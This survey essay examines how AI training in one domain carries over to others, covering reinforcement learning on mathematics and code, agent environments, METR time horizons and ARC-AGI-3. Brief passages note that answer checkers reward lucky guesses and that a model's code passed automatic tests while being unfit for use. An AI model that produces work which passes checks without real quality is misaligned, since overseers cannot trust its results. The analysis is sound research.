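Similarity between two kinds of data seems to be the best guide to whether training on one improves performance on the other. *Domain Pre-training Impact on Representations* (2025) compared models trained on seven collections of text. Results on tests from a different field were mixed, with larger gains when the two fields used similar sequences of words. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found the same pattern within multilingual models, where the mechanisms used for grammar in one language carried over better to languages with similar grammar.

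*Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) looked for such effects in 52 existing models whose training data was public. Model size and the total amount of data accounted for only 41% of the variation in scores on one programming test. Allowing each kind of text to have its own effect raised this to 92%.

They also estimated that code and mathematics help more together than separately, as do code and science, while mathematics and books interfere with each other. The evidence for these combinations is thin, because including them raised the share of variation explained on a typical benchmark only from 90.6% to 91.2%. Some estimates for single kinds of text are also odd. For example, mathematics appeared to help programming almost three times as much as code did. Hamidieh and colleagues warn that these are associations, and the models differed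 in many other ways.

They then trained small models on the mixtures their method predicted would be best and worst for three tests. The "best" mixture beat the "worst" in all six comparisons, but an even mixture beat the "best" in one comparison and lost to the "worst" in another. The "best" mixture for programming also contained a lot of code, so its success came partly from training directly on code.

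Transfer between language and images runs mostly from language to images. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) kept the amount of visual data fixed and added more and more text. The models steadily improved at understanding images and at generating images that matched their descriptions. The models with more text also had more training overall, so the comparison was not at equal compute. Learning to understand images also helped with generating them, but learning to generate images had almost no effect on other skills.

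*Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) comes closer to an equal comparison. Its models answered questions about images better after training on varied data than after training on a larger amount of data made for that task. Even unlabeled video helped. Adding visual data barely changed the models' performance on text. On this evidence, progress in language should bring some progress in understanding images, but there is no reason to expect that progress in generating images will improve writing.

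## Whether reinforcement learning on mathematics and code improves other skills

Pretraining exposes a language model to examples of almost every skill, so it is hard to tell where any one skill came from. Reinforcement learning comes later and can be much narrower, so researchers can train a model only on mathematics problems and then test its other skills. Most of these experiments find gains outside mathematics, mainly in fields that were probably common in the pretraining data. Other skills barely improve, and some get worse.

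### How a model learns from one problem

Take the problem "How many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5?" There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, but 6 numbers are multiples of both, so the answer is 33 + 20 − 6 = 47. With the settings that Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) used in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, training on this problem would go as follows:

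1. The model writes 16 solutions. It picks each word partly at random, so the solutions differ. Suppose 4 of them end in 47, 9 forget the overlap and end in 53, and 3 end in something else.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each solution and compares it with 47. A match scores 1 and anything else scores 0.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score, then divides by the standard deviation of the scores, 0.43. Each correct solution ends up with about 1.73 and each wrong one with about −0.58.
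4. It adjusts the model's weights to make the words of the correct solutions more likely and the words of the wrong ones less likely. A cap keeps each adjustment small. If a word in a correct solution had a 30% chance of appearing, the algorithm gains nothing by raising that chance above 36%.

The program doesn't check the reasoning, so a lucky guess of 47 gets the same score as a 47 reached by sound reasoning. If all 16 solutions are right or all are wrong, every adjusted score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Cheng and colleagues therefore removed problems that a weak model solved at least 15 times out of 16, and problems that a strong model never solved.

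Reinforcement learning on mathematics strengthens some habits that are useful only for counting problems, such as subtracting items that were counted twice. Other habits it strengthens, such as testing an answer on a smaller case, could also help with a chemistry question or a contract. How much this training improves other skills depends partly on how much it strengthens these more general habits.

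### Karpathy's verifiability argument

The method needs an easy and reliable way to check answers. For code, Cheng and colleagues ran each program and gave it a score of 1 only if it passed every test. Correct answers in science can be worded in many ways, so they used a small language model to judge whether an answer matched the reference. That comparison isn't possible for a short story, which has no reference answer.

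Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, argues that the first jobs AI can take over will be those whose results can be verified. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* explains his view that programmers used to automate tasks whose steps they could specify, whereas reinforcement learning can automate tasks if somebody can verify the result. Karpathy points out that OpenAI's best coding model could spend an hour restructuring a large program while the company's free voice assistant struggled with simple questions. He acknowledges that this is partly because the voice assistant used an older model.

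His argument is about which skills developers can train directly. It implies uneven progress only if training one skill does little to improve others, because otherwise training on code would also improve the skills nobody can check.

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Where and What to Reward?* by training copies of a 4-billion-weight Qwen model, made by Alibaba. One copy practised on 5,000 competition mathematics problems, and its answers were checked automatically. Another practised on 5,000 conversational requests, and its responses were scored by a *reward model*, a network trained to predict which responses people prefer.

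| Test | Before training | After mathematics | After conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH500) | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 58.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 |
| Open-ended requests (AlpacaEval 2) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 |

Training on mathematics greatly improved programming and also helped with open-ended requests, though less than half as much as training on conversation did. A model trained on 46 times as many questions from many fields, with answers checked against references, did not close that gap, scoring only 30.3 on the open-ended test. These results fit Karpathy's argument.

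The conversation column fits Karpathy's view less well. Training with a learned reward and no reference answers greatly improved conversation, and it improved mathematics almost as much as mathematics training did. So a lack of automatic checks may be less of a barrier than Karpathy suggests, at least where people can recognise a good answer. But clients may not be able to tell a sound legal letter from a confident, wrong one. Also, another language model judged the open-ended test, and it may favour the same kinds of answers as the reward model.

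### Training on mathematics alone

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known experiment on this question. The researchers trained two versions of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 47,000 mathematics problems, one by reinforcement learning and the other by fine-tuning on worked solutions from a larger Qwen model, with the wrong ones removed.

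| Test | Before training | Fine-tuning on solutions | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |

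The two versions were about equally good at mathematics, but fine-tuning badly damaged several other skills, while reinforcement learning preserved or improved them. No one could have predicted this difference from the mathematics scores alone.

Huan and colleagues traced the difference to how much each method changed the model. In a reply to a request for a resignation email, reinforcement learning had changed the ranking of only 14 words or word parts, while fine-tuning had changed 158. Many of those 158 were terms such as "wait" and "alternatively", which suit a long calculation better than an email. Reinforcement learning uses solutions the model wrote itself, so it mostly adjusts what the model already does, while fine-tuning trains it to write like another model.

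*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports a similar result within mathematics. A small Qwen model trained to find counterexamples to false theorems improved from 83% to 88% on school arithmetic problems when the training included reinforcement learning, but did not improve when it was trained only to imitate solutions.

Huan and colleagues also calculated a "transferability index", the average relative gain on other tests divided by the average relative gain on mathematics. The reinforcement-trained model's index for other reasoning tests was about 80%, but it would be about 15% without the planning test, where the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4, a relative gain of more than 500%. Fine-tuning raised the planning score just as much while it damaged other skills, so the original model may simply have had trouble answering in the required form.

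In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), a Berkeley group led by a different Cheng, repeated the experiment on a second model family. They trained a Qwen model and one of Google's Gemma models on nearly the same mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tests one got better while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training improved its programming without improving everything else.

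Part of the difference between the two models may come from their earlier training. Google had already trained the Gemma model to follow instructions, while the Qwen model had only been pretrained. A model that has never learned to answer questions properly can gain a lot from almost any practice at answering them. Even so, transfer measured in one model may not carry over to another.

The Berkeley group also tested whether early scores could predict later ones. They fitted curves to the Qwen models' scores over the first 200 training steps, then trained to step 350, nearly doubling the total computing. The curves predicted later mathematics scores well but were much less reliable for coding and planning.

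### Which fields need their own training

For the earlier study, Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues built Guru, a collection of 92,000 problems covering mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, tables and "simulation", in which a model must work out what a program does without running it. They trained separate copies of a Qwen model, each on 3,000 problems from one field.

The model's performance in mathematics, code and science improved after training on other fields. Its performance on logic, simulation and table problems improved substantially only after training on the same kind of problem. The researchers suggest that pretraining had included plenty of mathematics, code and science but little of the other three, so reinforcement learning could draw out skills the model already had. They did not measure what was in the pretraining data.

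In *When Domains Interact*, a smaller Qwen model showed the same pattern. Training on puzzles raised its mathematics score by 18 points, not far below the 26 points from training on mathematics. But on a logic test about people who always lie or always tell the truth, mathematics training raised accuracy only from 21% to 30%, while training on that kind of problem raised it to 98%.

Transfer also depended on difficulty. In the Guru experiments, training on other fields readily raised scores on easy mathematics and programming tests, but raised scores on hard ones much less. Training on harder problems could narrow the benefit. A model trained only on difficult mathematics problems did better on AIME than one trained on a mixture of easy and difficult problems (21.7 against 15.8), but worse on short programming tasks (73.1 against 82.3). This is a problem for forecasts based on the best models,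 because their developers need ever harder problems to keep improving them.

Several other studies find losses, often when a model trains on one field after another:

- In *When Domains Interact*, a model that had learned science and then trained on mathematics lost 12.9 points on the science test. In the opposite order, its science score was 2.5 points higher than after science training alone.
- *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) reports that models trained on mathematics before conversation ended up 9.6 points worse at conversation than models trained only on conversation. Training on conversation first cost only 1.3 points in mathematics.
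- Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026), in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, trained a model on code, mathematics, question answering and creative writing in turn. A short return to mathematics at the end raised its mathematics score from 57.7 to 66.0.

The last result suggests that the model had kept some of the lost skill, since a little training restored much of it. Training on several fields together also avoids most of the loss. Cheng and colleagues found that a mixture of all six Guru fields worked about as well for each field as training on that field alone, and *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) reports little interference among five fields trained together. A developer can therefore improve many skills in one model at once, but still has to collect problems for each one.

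The findings on mathematics and code are harder to reconcile. Huan and colleagues and Yin and colleagues found that mathematics training improved programming, but a survey, *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), cites experiments in which it lowered coding scores by about 3% while raising logic puzzle scores by 13%. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026), models learned to pick the best of several solutions. Practice with mathematics solutions helped them pick better programs, but practice with programs helped little with mathematics. The researchers suggest that code tests are less reliable than checks of mathematical answers, since a faulty program can pass its tests. If so, better tests could reduce the asymmetry.

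### New skills or existing ones

When training on puzzles improves a model's mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics does, the model has probably not learned much new mathematics. Yin and colleagues found that training on only 1,000 prompts produced most of the gains in mathematics and code. Cheng and colleagues describe other researchers' experiments in which models improved at reasoning after receiving random or deliberately wrong rewards. This worked well with Qwen models but much less well with other model families. Since most experiments on transfer use Qwen, they may overstate how much other models would gain.

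The Berkeley group offers a mathematical account of how reinforcement could improve some skills and harm others without teaching anything new. It treats a model as first choosing a strategy and then carrying it out. With a single training problem, the chance of choosing a strategy on a different question changes as follows:

new chance ∝ old chance × (chance on the training problem after training / before training)^overlap

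The overlap measures how similarly the model represents the two questions, and is 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose the model either works step by step or recalls an answer, and training on a mathematics problem raises the chance that it works step by step from 40% to 80%. On a legal question with an overlap of 0.5, where the model used to choose each strategy half the time, it now works step by step about 71% of the time. That helps if answering requires applying a rule to complicated facts, but hurts if it requires recalling the date of a statute.

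This is a simplified model, but the researchers found signs of such a shift in real solutions. They compared a Qwen model's answers to 240 questions before and after mathematics training, with 16 answers per question each time. The average number of different approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the trained model's answers used an approach that had not appeared in the original 16. On one programming question, the original model always compared every pair of positions, while the trained one usually chose a faster search. The original model might also have found the faster search with more attempts.

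A model's success rate on a single attempt measures its reliability, while the share of problems it solves at least once in many attempts measures its range. On a planning task called BoxNet, training raised the Qwen model's success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% on a single attempt, and from 34% to 51% when one success in 1,024 attempts was enough. On mathematics, training usually made the model more reliable but narrowed the range of problems it could solve. Training also extended the range on logic puzzles in the Guru experiments, which suggests that reinforcement learning can teach new skills in fields where a model starts out weak. Those fields also gained the least from training in other fields.

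### Training agents in simulated workplaces

All of these tests use set questions. An *agent* is a model that acts over many steps, for instance by searching a website and then placing an order. Developers train agents in *environments*, which are simulated settings that respond to each action. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models in five environments, including an online shop, a household and a crafting game.

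The smaller model, with 3 billion weights, gained about 51 points on average in the environment where it trained and 3.3 points in the other four. The larger one, with 7 billion, gained about 41 and 3.4 points. These models had learned to follow instructions before the experiment, so they had one less easy way to improve, which may explain why the transfer looks so much weaker than in the experiments on mathematics.

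The averages hide large differences between training tasks. Practice answering questions with a search engine raised the larger model's score in the online shop from 28.6 to 47.1, because both tasks involve choosing search terms and picking out relevant results. Practice in BabyAI, a simple grid world, lowered the same score to 10.3. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and the model had come to rely on the list. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) also reports that training agents in one environment often made them worse in others.

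Companies now build more realistic environments. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026) describes a simulated customer-support department made by Surge, a company that sells training data. After training there, a model did 11.4 points better on new tasks in the same department and 4.5 to 7.4% better on three outside tests. Surge has an interest in this result, and one of the outside tests is also about customer service. Still, the result suggests that training in a varied environment can teach skills that are useful elsewhere.

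### What developers' spending implies

Burnham saw developers' spending on one industry after another as possible evidence of weak transfer, but he also recognised that this spending could be worthwhile even if most of a skill came from general ability.

For example, suppose a model scores 40 on an accounting test, training on code raises that to 55, and adding an accounting environment would raise it to 70. Training on code produced half of the total gain. If the other 15 points would bring in $50 million of business and the environment costs $5 million, the developer should still buy it. The purchase shows that direct training adds something valuable, but not how much of the skill would have come from other training.

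The amount of training a model needs for each new industry would be better evidence. If skills carried over well, a model already trained in ten industries should need much less practice in the eleventh. In a small version of this test by Xi and colleagues, a model that trained in the online shop before the crafting game scored 82.5 on the game, against 80.9 for a model that trained only on the game. The earlier training added little to the final score. Developers know how much earlier training helps much larger models with many more environments, but they rarely publish such figures.

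### Lee's comparison with robot simulators

The journalist Timothy B. Lee has a different explanation for why programming and mathematics have advanced faster than other skills. In *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* (2026), he compares training environments with the simulators that robot makers use. The company Figure trained a robot to walk in simulation, and the real robot could then walk without any changes. Hammering a nail is much harder to learn this way because a hammer, unlike a floor, shifts as the robot uses it, and a robot that practises with slightly wrong forces may learn a grip that fails in reality.

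Lee thinks programming and mathematics, like walking, can be simulated well enough to train AI. A programming language follows the same rules in training as at work, and a computer can check a proof written in the language Lean. Most other office work depends on how people behave, which he considers almost impossible to simulate. He therefore doubts that AI will cause massive disruption in other professions in 2027 or 2028.

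The agent that learned to depend on BabyAI's list of actions is evidence for his view, since it had adapted to a peculiarity of its training environment. Yin and colleagues' results are some evidence against his view. Their reward model was a crude simulation of human preferences, yet training against it made a model much better at open-ended requests. But a reader's reaction to one reply is far easier to simulate than a negotiation that lasts for weeks.

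Lee's explanation, like Karpathy's, depends on weak transfer. If transfer were strong, a model that learned to plan and check its work by programming might handle a client reasonably well without practising on a simulated one. The direct test would be to train a model in a simulated law office and compare its improvement there with its improvement on real clients' work. Harvey's near-doubling on legal tasks doesn't settle this, because the company measured it on tasks it had held back from its own set, not on real cases.

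### Whether people generalise better

Ilya Sutskever, another founder of OpenAI, said in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that today's models generalise much worse than people. He described two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes excellent at it. The other practises for 100 hours, also does well, and probably has the better career. Sutskever thinks models are like the first student, but more extreme.

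One reply is that the second student's 100 hours come on top of years of schooling and a brain shaped by evolution, so a fair comparison should count pretraining as part of the model's general education. Sutskever answers that programming and advanced mathematics are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them specifically, yet people learn both from relatively little practice.

Research on human training complicates his comparison. Gobet and Sala found that in well-controlled studies, practicing chess, music or memory exercises did not measurably improve distant skills. The second student may therefore do better because of abilities she already had, not because her practice carried over. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, training on 5,000 mathematics problems raised a model's programming score by 24 points, though much of that gain probably came from skill the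 model already had.

Sutskever's claim is more convincing when applied to small changes in a familiar task. A person who spent a week playing a game with a list of permitted moves would probably not get worse at shopping online.

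## Where recent progress has carried over and where it has not

In November 2026, AI systems were much better at some kinds of intellectual work than at others. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The proof was written in Lean, which lets a computer check every step, and Anthropic then used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. In the same issue, Mowshowitz called AI systems "remarkably bad" at writing.

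### Jaggedness

Researchers call an AI system *jagged* when it is far above people on some tasks and below them on others that look similar or easier. The metaphor comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), an experiment by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues with 758 management consultants. It used two kinds of task, both of which looked like ordinary consulting work. On 18 tasks about developing and marketing a product, consultants who used GPT-4 worked about 25% faster than those who did not, and graders rated their work higher. On a business case that required combining a spreadsheet with interview notes, the GPT-4 users were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer.

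In 2024 Karpathy used the phrase "jagged intelligence" to describe models that could solve hard mathematics problems but gave 9.11 as larger than 9.9. He said that people's abilities, by contrast, are closely correlated and grow together from birth to adulthood.

That contrast is consistent with the benchmark statistics, even though scores correlate more strongly across AI models than mental test scores do across people. A correlation shows whether the models that do better on one test also do better on another, while jaggedness is how uneven a model's skills are relative to people's. Suppose three models score 60, 70 and 80 on an algebra test where people average 50, and 10, 20 and 30 on a clock-reading test where people average 90. The two tests correlate perfectly across the models, yet all three models are jagged because they beat the human average in algebra and fall far below it in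 clock reading. Researchers therefore need human scores to see how far a model's weak skills lag behind its strong ones.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's yardstick is the time that a task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. Professionals with about five years' experience on average attempt most of the tasks. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the task's length, and relies on estimates for the rest.
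2. An AI agent attempts each task six times. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them.
3. METR fits an S-shaped curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the task's length.
4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's 50% time horizon.

This is the same kind of curve as in the Epoch Capabilities Index, but with doublings of task length in place of points of capability. If an agent has a horizon of four hours and a slope of 0.7, a one-hour task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, and the agent succeeds about 80% of the time, so its 80% time horizon is one hour. A 16-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, and the agent succeeds about 20% of the time.

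The horizon measures how hard a task is by how long it takes people, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. This length is only a rough guide to difficulty. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

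Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) used a larger set of tasks and estimated a doubling time of 131 days, or a little over four months, for models since 2023.

These growth rates are more reliable than the horizons. If METR overestimated every human time by a factor of two, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the time it takes horizons to double would not change. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data under several assumptions about the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons rose by 28 to 47% when the analysis accounted for failed human attempts, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people could shift them by a factor of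 2.3 either way. One untested possibility is that METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and could make the doubling time wrong too.

Other critics object to the tasks. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that the tasks involve no other people or agents, rarely limit resources and rarely penalize mistakes. METR acknowledges these differences from real work. It also notes that its human completion times are for newcomers with no prior knowledge of the project, such as freelance contractors.

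### Horizons in different fields

In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR applied the same idea to nine other benchmarks, estimating some of the human times. Horizons for science questions, contest mathematics and programming were mostly between one and a few hours. Horizons for operating a computer by looking at its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. But horizons in most fields were growing at similar rates, typically doubling about every four months.

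When two capabilities improve at the same rate, the gap between their levels can be converted into a delay. A 40-fold gap is about 5.3 doublings and a 100-fold gap about 6.6, so at four months per doubling, computer use was roughly two years behind programming. Someone forecasting computer use in 2027 could look at what models did in programming in 2025. This method works only while both fields keep improving at the same rate, and developers were working hard on both.

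Tesla's driver-assistance software was an exception and improved much more slowly than the language models did at their tasks. It is a different kind of system, trained separately by a different company, so progress in language models could not directly improve it.

These results, like the benchmark correlations, fit both the shared-ability view and the separate-skills view, because nobody measured the horizon of a skill that developers had neglected.

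Automatic tests and human review can also give very different results for the same programming work. In METR's *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from real software projects. Its code passed the automatic tests 38% of the time, but none of the work that METR's reviewers examined was good enough to add to the project unchanged. For example, it lacked proper documentation or tests of its own. The model is now old, so the size of the gap has probably changed.

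A later analysis, *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon*, looked for jaggedness within METR's main set of tasks by testing features that might make a task unusually easy or hard for AI compared with people. Only one feature, whether known approaches are enough to solve the task, had a statistically significant effect in the expected direction, and it was barely significant on one measure. Testing many features can easily produce one such result by chance. The analyst still believes that AI abilities are uneven and suspects that METR's tasks are too alike to show it, since all of them are software tasks that a program can grade.

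### METR's update of November 2026

By spring 2026 METR was running out of hard tasks. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which it fails half the time, so measuring it requires tasks the agent fails. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, as Understanding AI explained in April. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or more. METR now warns that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable when measured with these tasks.

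*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) presents new results on much longer tasks and more open-ended ones related to AI research. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, says that some capabilities continue to improve exponentially. It also says that METR's original chart showed a doubling every four months, but that figure matches METR's later estimates. Kwa and colleagues first reported seven months.

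The open-ended tasks test whether progress on checkable work carries over to work that depends on judgement. In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that the researchers considered none of the designs useful. It also reports that METR calls newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, whereas models a year ago were "clearly below the bar".

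These statements could both be true, because a design might barely meet a minimum standard of quality and still not be one that METR would want to run. Newsroom America does not explain how the two judgements relate. Together, they suggest that models have improved noticeably at designing evaluations but are not yet much help to experts.

In another task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Judging arguments well matters for AI research because someone has to decide which ideas deserve an expensive experiment before there are any results.

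Results like these are much harder to turn into a trend than time horizons. A move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" could be a large step or a small one, since nobody knows how far apart the categories are. A count of zero useful designs is also not very informative. If METR had scored 20 designs, for example, a model that produced a useful one 14% of the time would have about a 5% chance of producing none. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

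METR's separate study of Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, has the same limitation. The roughly twofold increase it measured in the pace of progress was on well-specified tests, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

An earlier METR experiment suggests that the lag has causes beyond the usual explanation, which is that developers can train models by reinforcement learning only where they can check the results. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which volunteers have competed since May 2024. The result is a training time, which is easy to check. Yet agents given up to $10,000 per attempt achieved little. GPT-5.5 cut the time by about 1% and Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%, while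 the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were random noise.

METR estimated that volunteers needed about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each 1% improvement. For these models, it calculated that people become better value than an agent at a budget between $0 and $3,300, though it considers the cost of human work very uncertain. The agents also started from a version that volunteers had already improved about 77 times, which left few easy gains. Still, the project's maintainer thought many of the agents' ideas were unoriginal, although about 70% could in principle have been used. The contest rewards finding a good new idea among many that fail, which is difficult even with an automatic check at the end. Newer models may do better.

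### Real research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI has data on a much larger body of real work, because its researchers use AI agents every day. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* compared how often agents completed the researchers' tasks on their own in March and in October:

| Human time needed | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI also found that agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. Task length may explain some of the difference, if monitoring jobs tend to be short. But the lowest rate was for writing code, the skill developers have concentrated on most. A model that is excellent at programming tests can evidently still struggle with specialised programming inside a large company's systems.

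According to Newsroom America, OpenAI's post says its models do worse on these real tasks than on the easier, more checkable ones in METR's original set. People disagree about what the gap means.

Part of the gap between METR's and OpenAI's results comes from how they measure time. METR uses the time a newcomer would need for a task, while OpenAI uses the time needed by its own researchers, who know their projects well. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites an estimate that someone with that knowledge can be up to ten times faster than a newcomer. A task that takes an OpenAI researcher two hours might then take a newcomer 20. Measured in newcomers' time, agents that complete nearly half of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks might have a horizon not far below the one METR reported for Claude Mythos Preview in the spring, which was at least 16 hours.

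The growth rates can also be compared roughly. Fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's two groups, treated as tasks of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, gives a 50% horizon on real tasks that rises from about 50 minutes in March to about 2 hours and 15 minutes in October. This means it doubled every five months, only slightly slower than the trend on METR's tasks.

By the same calculation, reliability improved much less, with the 80% horizon rising only from about 13 minutes to 16. Naam also gets 16 minutes for October, after some adjustments. Agents became much more likely to finish a long job but hardly more reliable on short ones. By contrast, the 50% and 80% horizons on METR's own tasks have followed very similar trends.

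Both estimates assume that the curve fits, and the second extends it from tasks that take several hours to tasks that take a few minutes. The mix of tasks may also have changed. Researchers tend to give agents harder and vaguer jobs as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. They might also have learned which jobs agents can do and stopped assigning the ones they can't, which would exaggerate the progress.

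If the pattern is real, progress in programming has carried over to AI research mainly for researchers who can try an agent on a four-hour job, check the result and discard the failures. They have gained a lot since March, while researchers who want to hand over small jobs without checking them have gained very little.

### A gap that closed in six months

On some tests, models have quickly gone from almost total failure to success. The clearest case of 2026 is ARC-AGI-3, the latest in a series of tests based on the ideas of the AI researcher François Chollet.

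In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet distinguishes between having a skill and being able to acquire skills. With enough training data or built-in knowledge, a developer can make a system almost arbitrarily skilled at a task, so a high score on a familiar task is weak evidence of the system's ability to learn. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns experience and prior knowledge into skill at tasks it has not prepared for. If one system wins 80% of its games at a new board game after ten practice games and another reaches the same rate after ten thousand, they are equally skilled, but the first is far better at acquiring the skill.

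Chollet's first test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles on coloured grids. The solver sees a few examples of a grid before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old answers should not help. The puzzles require only basic knowledge, such as counting and recognising objects.

Language models scored poorly on the first version of ARC-AGI for five years. In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, after training that had included most of the public practice puzzles. ARC-AGI-2, released a few months later, had harder puzzles of the same kind. o3 scored only a few percent on it, so what it had learned from the first set helped little with the second.

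ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small interactive games that come without instructions. A model has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score also depends on how many actions the model takes compared with people, so a model can finish a game and still score badly.

People can solve all the games in ARC-AGI-3, one of the tests that the ARC Prize foundation runs. When the test came out in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6, according to a revised version of the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July, and in September ARC Prize published two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%.

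The two scores for Astra come from different *harnesses*, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions. The 62.7% comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every developer, and ARC Prize treats it as the figure to compare with other models. The 99.9% comes from a harness with features OpenAI designed to manage which information the model can see during a long game. The model was the same in both tests, so the extra 37 points came from the harness. Comparing March's 0.50% with September's 99.9% would therefore attribute all of the improvement to the model, when part of it came from the harness. Even on the Standard harness, the best score rose by more than 60 points in six months.

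It is hard to say whether this rise shows a general ability to learn or targeted work on such games. ARC Prize scored the models on unpublished games, so the models could not have memorised solutions. The models came from two developers, neither of which sells anything resembling these games. If developers had put no special effort into such games, the rise would be strong evidence for the shared-ability view.

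But ARC-AGI is one of the most prominent tests in the field, and its games are well suited to reinforcement learning. They have fixed rules and a definite end, so a developer could write thousands of similar games and let a model practise on them. The model would then be familiar with that kind of game, even though each of ARC Prize's games would still be new to it. By Chollet's own definition, outsiders would need to know how much practice a model had to judge its ability to learn, and developers don't publish that.

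The low starting scores are not strong evidence that the skills are separate either, because the designers of each new version look for tasks that people find easy and current models find hard.

Astra's results on other tasks count against the strong form of the shared-ability view. Astra doubled the previous best score on unfamiliar games, but the following month it ranked 24th of 33 in Vals AI's test of legal work. The two tests can be compared by ranking, though not by percentage score. If learning new games and legal drafting drew mainly on the same ability, a model so far ahead at one should not have been in the bottom third at the other.

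ARC-AGI-3 also suggests that published lists of things AI cannot do can go out of date. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026*, published in April, noted that AI had achieved a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, yet the best model read clocks with hands correctly only about half the time. It also reported that robots completed 12% of household tasks. The clock result is more likely to be out of date than the robot result, because a program can draw millions of clock faces with known answers, and a developer could train a model on them directly. Training robots to handle household objects is harder to do cheaply, for the reasons Lee gave about robot simulators.

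### Mollick's tests of Claude Fable 5.2

Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship who helped run the 2023 experiment with consultants, looked for the remaining gaps by giving Claude Fable 5.2 large and varied assignments in November 2026, before the model's public release. In his newsletter, One Useful Thing, he calls it "Jagged AGI", meaning that it is as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer but still much worse than people at important parts of many of those tasks.

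Mollick's first tests were close to what developers train for. Fable turned a small USB keyboard with a few lit keys into a game console, although he could find no public instructions for doing so. It used the code of two existing apps to work out how to control the keys and wrote six games, all on the first try.

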